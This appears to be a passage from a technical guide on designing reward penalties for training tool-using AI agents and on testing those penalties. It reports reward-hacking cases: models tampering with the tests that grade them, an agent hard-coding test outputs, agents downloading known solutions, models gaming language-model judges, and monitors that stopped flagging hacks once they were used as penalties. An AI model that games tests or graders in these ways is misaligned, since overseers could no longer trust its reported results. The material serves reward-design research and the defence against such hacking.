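Both exits led to a neutral reward, whereas an honest failure would have led to a negative one. To find such exits, a designer can list every way an episode can end, including a crash, a malformed command, a question to the user and the step limit, and compare the reward for each with the reward for an honest failed attempt. Asking a question should still be worthwhile when the request is ambiguous. Cursor wanted Composer to ask in those cases, but the reward never made asking worse than editing.

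### Keeping the agent at work

Li and Shi recommend penalising specific acts, never a lack of progress. They also recommend keeping the outcome reward and pairing each penalty with a fulfilment credit, which gives the agent something to do instead of the forbidden act.

Penalising the amount of work is especially risky. *Kevin* (2025), which trained models to write programs for graphics processors, tried penalising a 14-billion-parameter model for long responses. After ten training steps, the model had stopped writing out its reasoning and its reward had collapsed. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) instead penalises the particular message that contains an error, such as a repeated or failed tool call. The penalty can cancel or reverse the credit that message would otherwise receive from a successful session.

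*AgentLTL* (2026) illustrates why training still needs an outcome reward. It checks records of tool calls against formal rules about order, which a model can satisfy by making almost no calls. The training reward therefore also included the correctness of the answer and similarity to a reference record. On held-out tasks, compliance rose from 0.51 to 0.77 and correctness from 0.30 to 0.73. The rise in correctness shows that the model did not comply by doing nothing. Without a run trained on compliance alone, however, the results don't show how much the other two terms contributed.

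Li and Shi's advice reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Training with both a penalty and credit still collapsed in two of the three theorem-proving runs, and the credit has no effect if the agent never performs the required act, as in the protected-file task.

*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) avoids setting a penalty. It samples several attempts at each task, keeps only those that succeed without a violation, and fine-tunes the model on them. An agent that does nothing contributes no examples, so training can't reinforce inaction. However, the model learns nothing from a task until at least one attempt succeeds without a violation.

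### Over-compliance

Penalties and credits can also make an agent follow the rules excessively if they stay at full strength after it has learned them. When Li and Shi trained a model this way on a four-stage series of file operations, it led to long episodes and lowered the model's final success rate.

Late in training, group-relative methods can encourage agents to run tests for their own sake. Suppose four rollouts all repair the service, and the designer gives a credit of 0.05 for every health test. Two rollouts run one test, one runs two and one runs three. The outcome rewards are equal, so only the credits distinguish the rollouts. Normalising the credits separately gives −0.90 to each rollout with one test, +0.30 to the one with two and +1.51 to the one with three, so training favours the rollouts with more tests.

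Giving credit for a test only when one is due helps, but an agent might then make a harmless change just to create a new reason to test. Limiting the credit to one per phase prevents this.

Episodes can grow longer even without penalties or credits. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) trained models on mathematics problems with a reward for correctness only. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the average number of turns with a tool call rose from 2.2 to 6.8, more than the paper estimated the problems reasonably required. To tell whether penalties or credits are causing long episodes, a designer therefore needs to compare against a run with the outcome reward alone.

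A penalty for skipping a tool does not ensure that a model uses the tool well. In *ParaVT* (2026), which trained models to analyse videos, tool calls fell from 2.5 per rollout to none within seven steps of ordinary training. A penalty for making no calls kept the models using tools, but the calls were still poorly formatted.

Adding a penalty for every step to discourage long episodes made learning less efficient in Li and Shi's four-stage task. They found this penalty useful only for very long tasks.

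### Fading penalties and credits

The alternative is to reduce the penalties and credits once the agent reliably follows the rules. The simplest schedule is a straight line:

weight at step t = starting weight × (1 − t ÷ T)

where T is the total number of training steps. *Think Outside the Policy* (2025) uses this schedule for a bonus that encourages a model to imitate expert solutions early in training.

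Kimi describes a similar approach for its K2.5 model, which learned to divide a task among several copies of itself. Training included extra rewards for starting copies in parallel and for having them finish their work, then gradually shifted the emphasis to success on the task. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) explains that reducing the extra rewards to zero prevents the model from earning them late in training by starting copies it doesn't need.

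Fading the credit isn't always necessary. In a separate theorem-proving experiment, Li and Shi gave a 4-billion-parameter model credit for reducing the number of goals left to prove. Final success was 100% when they kept the credit at full strength throughout and 99% when they faded it. Earning more of this credit meant getting closer to a finished proof, so the model had little to gain from collecting it in other ways. By contrast, an agent rewarded for a habit such as running tests can keep earning credit by repeating the habit without making progress.

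Removing a training signal can also bring the old behaviour back. Verma reports that a search agent trained without rewards for its behaviour made excessive tool calls. The risk is greatest for rules that the outcome reward doesn't reinforce. If skipping verification saves a step without lowering the outcome reward, training will favour skipping it again once the penalty is gone.

For this reason, the designer should fade a penalty according to measured violations, not just the number of training steps. The learned multiplier described earlier does this automatically. With a limit of 0.01 violations per episode and η = 0.5, a multiplier of 1 falls by 0.005 after each batch without violations and reaches 0 after 200 of them. It rises again if violations return. Penalties for forbidden shortcuts should stay in place, since even a brief return to a shortcut can do harm, and a penalty doesn't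 reduce the reward of an agent that never breaks the rule.

### Gaming the judge

Some requirements, such as making a careful diagnosis, are hard to express as a predicate. Designers may use a language model to judge them, but the agent then learns to produce what the judge accepts. In the earlier examples, one judge misclassified empty commands as useful work, and another accepted generic descriptions as accurate.

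Li and Shi compared a self-critic with an exact rule, and training with the self-critic failed. The critic's false positives explain this failure better than their argument that an agent learns to game a learned judge, since the critic missed no violations.

Other critics detected errors that were visible in a single action but rarely detected violations that depended on earlier actions, such as overwriting a file without reading it first. Neither giving the critic the rules nor using a larger model helped. A short program can make this check exactly by keeping a list of the files read so far.

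A designer can still use a language model to choose which episodes a person should read, without using its judgments in the reward. On airline episodes that broke no explicit rule, the self-critic predicted failure with an F1 score of 0.63, compared with 0.23 for the rules about content. But when Li and Shi used the same critique as a training reward, the agent's task reward stayed at about zero.

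If a judge has to affect the reward, two precautions limit what an agent can gain by fooling the judge. The first is to give credit for good behaviour only when the task succeeds, as Verma recommends and as Li and Shi did with their most consistent signal. The second is to add exact checks that can only lower the reward. *Lean4AgenticRL* never rewards a step for passing its six checks, so the agent can't earn reward just by passing them. It relies on its other rewards to keep the agent working.

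### Moving to an exploit that no rule covers

Closing one shortcut doesn't make honest work easier, so an agent may look for another. *From Rebound to Remedy* reports this in two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, which could tamper with the tests that graded their programs. Their first attempts at tampering failed, and within about ten training steps they were trying to solve the problems honestly. They seldom succeeded, and after about 25 steps they returned to tampering, using a different form that worked. This happened in all five runs of each model. Easier problems kept Phi-4-mini from returning to tampering, but not Llama, which still solved fewer of them.

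The first form of tampering stopped because it didn't work, not because of a penalty, but a penalty that removes its reward could have the same effect. This outcome isn't inevitable, since fixed penalties succeeded in *Countdown-Code*.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tried to keep up with new exploits by writing penalties during training. They worked on counselling replies and short stories, where no program can check quality. The main reward came from a preference model, which learns from human choices between pairs of responses. Their method, Dynalize, adds a cycle that runs every five training steps:

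1. A large language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores and looks for flaws that the preference model seems to reward.
2. It can propose a new penalty if it finds the same flaw in responses to at least two prompts. A second check rejects proposals that overlap with existing penalties, and each cycle adds at most one.
3. A smaller model checks every new response against the whole list and deducts 0.5 for each penalty that applies.
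4. The program removes a penalty when none of the sampled responses triggers it any longer.

Baldo and colleagues trained a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters for 200 steps and measured quality with separate benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Checkpoint | Preference model only | With evolving penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, scored from 1 to 6 | Best | 3.69 | 3.92 |
| Counselling, scored from 1 to 6 | Final | 3.37 | 3.80 |
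| Creative writing, scored from 0 to 100 | Best | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Creative writing, scored from 0 to 100 | Final | 54.8 | 60.5 |

Without the penalties, the preference model's score kept rising while the benchmark scores fell. Quality improved for longer when the penalties were used, and fell only slightly from its peak. The language model that wrote the penalties also graded the benchmarks, which could have favoured the method, but the method kept its advantage when two other models graded the same counselling conversations.

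New patterns kept appearing almost to the end of both runs. The counselling run produced 20 penalties, the last three at steps 177, 182 and 187. The writing run produced 15, the last at step 180. The most common flaws became rarer but never disappeared, so their penalties stayed and the list of penalties tended to grow.

The number of penalties probably overstates the number of distinct exploits. At least five of the 20 counselling penalties, added between steps 25 and 177, concern explanations the patient hadn't asked for. Either the policy kept finding variations or the language model kept describing the same flaw in new words. In the second case, one flaw could trigger several deductions, which the overlap check was meant to prevent.

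Repairing the preference model did not end the problem either. Baldo and colleagues retrained it with about 15,000 extra pairs of responses that showed the flaws they had found. A new policy trained on it still got worse after an initial improvement, and most of the flaws it exploited were different. The retrained model's accuracy on ordinary test pairs was 78.6%, compared with 78.5% before, so accuracy on these pairs did not reveal the old flaws or the new ones.

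Evolving penalties can address an exploit only after it has appeared. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew just as it did without penalties until the list included a penalty that explicitly covered the habit. This delay matters little for a verbal habit but could be serious for an agent that deletes data. The experiments didn't include agents that use tools. A designer could use the same kind of search to suggest new rules for such an agent, then have a person turn the sound ones into predicates.

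Penalising behaviour that a monitor detects can also teach a model to hide it. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026), monitors used directly as training penalties eventually stopped flagging known examples of hacking.

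## Testing the penalties before and during training

After writing the penalties and setting their sizes, the designer can still only predict what training will reinforce. Many errors in that prediction are easy to find before training, because a short script can carry out an exploit that a model might need thousands of rollouts to discover. Other errors appear only when a real policy optimises the reward, so testing has to continue during training.

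### Scripting the exploits

For each rule, the designer writes down the easiest way to earn reward without serving the rule's purpose. Li and Shi did this for all five of their theorem-proving signals before training on any of them. The designer then scripts each exploit as a policy, runs it in the environment and compares its return with that of a scripted policy that does the task carefully.

In the repair example, suppose the fault lies in one of three components with equal probability, and each component has its own log. The reward is now:

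- 1 for closing the incident with the service healthy, after a passed health test
- −0.02 for every step
- −0.05 for a log query that returns nothing new
- −0.20 for a diagnosis or repair whose prerequisites are missing
- −0.50, with no reward for closing, if the agent closes without a passed health test since its last change

The agent can also stop without closing the incident and receive no further penalty. The last column of the table adds a deduction of 0.20 for each repair that doesn't fix the service.

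| Script | What it does | Average steps | Service healthy | Return | Return with the extra rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Reads the three logs, diagnoses, repairs, tests and closes | 7 | Always | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Ritual | Takes the components in a fixed order: queries the log, ignores it, blames that component, repairs it and tests | 9 | Always | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Pad | Follows the careful path and adds 13 harmless commands | 20 | Always | 0.60 | 0.60 |
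| Guess | Repairs the components in a fixed order without a diagnosis, testing after each | 5 | Always | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Quit | Stops at once | 0 | Never | 0 | 0 |
| Skip | Follows the careful path but closes without a test | 6 | Always | −0.62 | −0.62 |
| Repeat | Sends the same log query until the step limit | 20 | Never | −1.35 | −1.35 |

Five of the seven scripts always leave the service healthy, so they have the same success rate. Without the extra rule, the ritual script scores within 0.04 of the careful one, a difference of two steps. It queries each component's log, then blames the component, then repairs it, so it breaks none of the other rules. The extra deduction widens the gap to 0.24. It also reflects real harm, because restarting the wrong component interrupts something that works.

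The careful policy needs a clear margin because its script always finds the fault, and a model won't always do so. Suppose a model reads all three logs, makes a correct first diagnosis with probability q, and otherwise tries the remaining components in random order. Without the extra rule, it earns more than the ritual script only if q exceeds 0.56. With the rule, the threshold falls to 0.38, slightly above the 0.33 that guessing would achieve.

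Even a trivial script can expose faults in a published environment. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, and the agent passes if it leaves the bookings unchanged. An agent that returned empty responses therefore passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o.

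In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of agents in 147 environments and found similar faults in 16. In one environment, the agents had to write a graphics driver, and 93% of the visible tests of one function expected it to report failure. A function that always reported failure supplied about 80% of each of the three best scores (0.71 to 0.76). The best honest driver scored 0.37. Zarov and colleagues now recommend automatic tests to check that empty, constant and do-nothing policies score about zero.

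Another useful script takes every available action. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested agents on simulated security incidents. An agent earned 1 point for each correct containment action, such as isolating an infected computer, and lost 0.5 for each wrong one, with a cap on the losses in each category. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and DeepSeek 3.2 acted in every episode and made at least one wrong containment in 90% to 97% of them. They still earned more on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was more selective.

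A designer can also ask a capable model to look for exploits. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) had three frontier models attack 1,860 terminal tasks without access to the grading code. They found exploits in 22% of the tasks, often several different ones in the same task.

### Why one target score isn't enough

In an automated test of the simulated repair environment *sre-gym*, a script follows the ideal sequence of actions for each of the 12 fault templates. The test fails if any score is below 0.70 or above 0.80. The lower limit catches changes that break the environment or stop it from rewarding a correct repair. The upper limit leaves room for a trained agent to improve.

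According to *Reward design*, the script earns 0.75 from the final grade and about 0.06 for its hypothesis, and the total of 0.81 "clamps to 0.80". But the only limit the document defines is 0.99. If scores were limited to 0.80, the test for scores above 0.80 could never fail.

The additional reward available above the script's score may also encourage the wrong kind of improvement. Most of it comes from a bonus of up to 0.10 for finishing in fewer steps than the script. The agent must complete both verification checks to earn this bonus, so the easiest steps to drop are probably the log queries.

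A larger weakness is that the test scores only a good policy. The careful script in the table above earns 0.86 with or without the extra rule, so checking that its score falls in a target range would never reveal that the ritual script earns 0.82. All of *sre-gym*'s automatic tests passed even though its random policy outscored a hand-written one. A better test compares the careful script with the highest-scoring exploit and rejects any reward change that narrows the gap between their scores below a set margin.

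Even that test uses a script that already contains the right actions, so only a training run can show whether a model will learn the careful policy.

### Testing each rule on good and bad behaviour

Each rule also needs its own test cases, including some that it must leave alone. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) applies this standard when it strengthens a weak set of software tests: a new test counts only if the correct program passes it and the exploit fails. For the repair example, the cases might include:

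| Rule | Must flag | Must leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated query | The same messages with new timestamps | The same query after a repair, with new messages |
| Missing prerequisite | A log query and a restart in the same message | An immediate restart when the alert reports that the component has stopped |
| Skipped verification | A passed test, then another change, then closing | A service that recovers by itself, which the agent tests before closing |
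| Tampering | An edit to the health test that the agent later reverses | A new test in a separate file |

The designer should check the reward the trainer receives as well as the penalty flag, since a floor on the reward can erase a deduction. *Reward design* lists tests for whether each part of the score can reach zero, can reach its maximum and stays within its range. These tests catch arithmetic mistakes, but a part can pass them all and still reward the wrong behaviour.

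Even experienced designers often write rules that are too strict. Zarov and colleagues corrected 23 environments in which checks blocked honest programs or the environment hid results from the agents. They advise measuring a check on real rollouts and using it only to record information at first. A designer can do the same with a new penalty by logging each deduction it would make and reading a sample of these before switching it on.

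### Pilot rollouts

Scripts show what the reward favours, but not what the model can do. A few dozen rollouts of the untrained model can reveal required actions that it attempts too rarely or never. If an action never appears in 50 rollouts, its true rate is probably below 6%, because at that rate 50 rollouts would miss it only about 5% of the time. Even at 6%, only 39% of groups of eight rollouts would contain the action, and at 1% only 8% would. A rare action therefore usually needs demonstrations too.

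The pilot also shows whether rewards differ between rollouts of the same task. Li and Shi checked this before rewarding partial progress in software repair, measured as the share of failing hidden tests that passed after the agent's changes. Two thirds of their 48 tasks had only one such test, so partial progress was impossible there. On the remaining tasks, all 156 rollouts from a 30-billion-parameter model scored zero, so training on this measure would have taught the model nothing.

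They found the opposite on a chain of file operations, where a 4-billion-parameter model's progress did vary. The model reached 34% final success when trained with the progress reward, compared with 1% when trained with the outcome reward alone.

Designers should also check that each penalty varies between rollouts, because penalizing a rule that every rollout breaks the same number of times gives no learning signal. They should measure each part of the reward separately, since the total can vary even when one part does not.

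Unexpected results are also worth investigating. Zhu and colleagues write that constant failure on easy tasks may mean the tasks are impossible, while success only on hard tasks may point to a shortcut. In CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, agents succeeded at one kind of attack so consistently that the researchers suspected a bug. They found that the agents could contact the target server directly from the same network. Closing this route lowered the success rate by 10%.

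### What to measure during training

The mean reward can overstate or understate a model's progress. The attacker in the port-scan study improved even though its mean reward stayed below that of the untrained model. *T1* (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model to work through a terminal. The training reward stayed flat for the last 60 steps, while success on a separate benchmark rose from about 57% to 64%.

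The main measure should therefore be success on a check that the reward doesn't use, with the same tasks each time. Wong and colleagues, for example, tested their trained models with the loophole disabled. The designer should also track violations, repeats, episode length, early stops and tool calls. Certain combinations suggest particular failures:

| Change during training | Likely explanation |
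|---|---|
| Reward rises while independent success falls | The agent is exploiting part of the reward |
| Violations, tool calls and success fall while early stops rise | Inaction trap |
| Violations fall and episodes grow longer, but success stays flat | Padding or ritual actions |
| Measured repeats fall, but tool calls and success don't change | The agent varies its commands to avoid the repeat penalty |
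| Episodes become much shorter and reward rises, but independent success doesn't | A shortcut that no rule covers |
| Episodes grow longer and independent success rises, then length levels off | Probably useful work |

The last pattern comes from *T1*, where the average number of turns rose from about 10 to 21 and then levelled off, while benchmark success improved. In another run, with a length penalty, episodes kept growing past 50 turns. But some of the extra turns in the successful run were probably wasted. On six tasks that the final model failed, it took 164 to 473 turns before running out of time, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol took 6 to 40 on the same tasks.

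Violations per episode can fall simply because the agent acts less. Barnes trained a 4-billion-parameter model on security incidents and found that it took containment actions in 75% of episodes and wrong ones in 70%, both lower than the rates for the three most active frontier models. But about 93% of the episodes with containment actions included a wrong one, much the same as for those models. The share of episodes with a submitted report also fell to 25%. Designers should therefore count violations per relevant action as well as per episode.

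Repeats are worth measuring even if the reward doesn't penalise them. *WebCoder* (2026), which trains agents to build websites, tracks the share of tool calls that repeat an earlier call with no change to the files in between. This share rose when the reward declined and fell as the reward recovered.

The count of repeated actions should include actions that earn no reward. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent earned a reward of 0.02 for each message it sent and learned to send duplicates. It also began to write duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward and would not have appeared in a count of messages alone.

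A designer can make some exploits easier to measure by planting them. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) builds shortcuts into environments so that a program can detect their use with certainty. In the repair example, the designer could leave an editable file that appears to set the health test's threshold but has no effect on the grade. Any attempt to change the file would show that the agent is willing to tamper with the test.

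### Reading the highest-scoring rollouts

Measures like these detect only the failures that someone has thought of. *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (2026) looked for one loophole, in which a model earns the maximum reward with a very short refusal. The average reward reached its maximum in 14 of 128 training steps, but never with a response shorter than 15 tokens. The paper acknowledges that this result rules out only that loophole.

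People therefore need to read rollouts, starting with those that earned the most reward. Every one to three days, Zarov and colleagues reconstructed what the agents had built in the three best sessions of each environment and checked what it did. One task asked for a database server written in Rust, but the agents had submitted a small Rust program that started a Python server.

In another task, the agents had to write a C compiler, which the environment graded on altered copies of known test programs. One agent ran the original programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a lookup table. The table matched all 518 altered copies and scored 1,247, while the best genuine compiler scored 289.

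Many rollouts with exactly the same score are another warning sign. When agents had to write an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level program format, 53 of 225 sessions ended with a score of 28.74, which was the score for printing "error" for every program. It was 75% of the best honest score.

Researchers have to keep reading the agents' sessions after fixing a loophole. Zarov and colleagues removed future versions of the code from the history of some software tasks because the agents could find the solution there. In a later check, agents in 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the solution from GitHub instead. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others.

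When inspecting every rollout closely is impractical, *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) recommends starting with groups in which few rollouts pass. In a group of eight, a single pass scores 0.875 above the group's mean, but if seven pass, each scores 0.125 above it, so an undetected hack does more damage when few rollouts pass. On programming problems, this order suppressed hacking with half as many checks, though the test had only three runs.

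Automatic detectors can help choose which episodes to read. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) looked for signs of reward hacking in games and simulated robots, such as unusual sequences of three actions. About one in five of their flags was wrong.

### Repeating runs and removing penalties

A single successful run is weak evidence that a penalty works. In an early theorem-proving run, Li and Shi found that rewarding progress made learning 2.4 times as fast. When they repeated the run with identical settings, the progress reward made learning slower. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model five times with the progress reward and five times with an outcome-only reward, and tested it on a fixed set of problems. The model reached 90% success after an average of 4.4 iterations with the progress reward and 7.0 with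 the outcome-only reward, so the progress reward made learning about 1.6 times as fast. The averages leave out one outcome-only run, which became unstable and stopped early.

The rarer a failure is, the more runs it takes to detect. If a method leads to hacking in 40% of runs, three runs will all show no hacking about 22% of the time, but ten runs will do so only 0.6% of the time. Runs must also be long enough for hacking to appear, since Wong and colleagues found that it began at different points in training.

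To learn what each penalty contributes, the designer removes one at a time and trains without it, whereas *Lean4AgenticRL* removed all its step checks together. With three penalties, there are five versions to train: one with every penalty, three with one penalty missing and one with only the outcome reward. Five runs of each make 25. The outcome-only version is necessary because two penalties may cover the same exploit, and removing only one of them would then change nothing.

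Changing one reward term can also show that a penalty is unnecessary. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer chemistry questions with software tools. One version of the reward measured only the share of required tool calls that the model made, and did not penalize extra calls. The model made 18.3 calls per question when about 3.2 were needed, and half of them repeated a tool it had already used. In 97% of episodes, it reached its call limit without answering. When the reward also measured the share of the model's calls that were correct, the model made 3.1 calls per question, rarely repeated a tool and always finished, without needing a separate penalty for repeats.

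The remaining test checks whether good behaviour lasts without the penalty. The designer continues training a copy of the trained model on the outcome reward alone and counts violations. This run should last at least as long as a new model trained only on that reward takes to start breaking the rule, or the test may end before the old behaviour returns.

The designer should also test the model without any help it won't have after training, such as an environment that refuses disallowed actions or displays the current phase. If violations return in either test, the designer can keep the penalty throughout training or have the deployed system enforce the rule.
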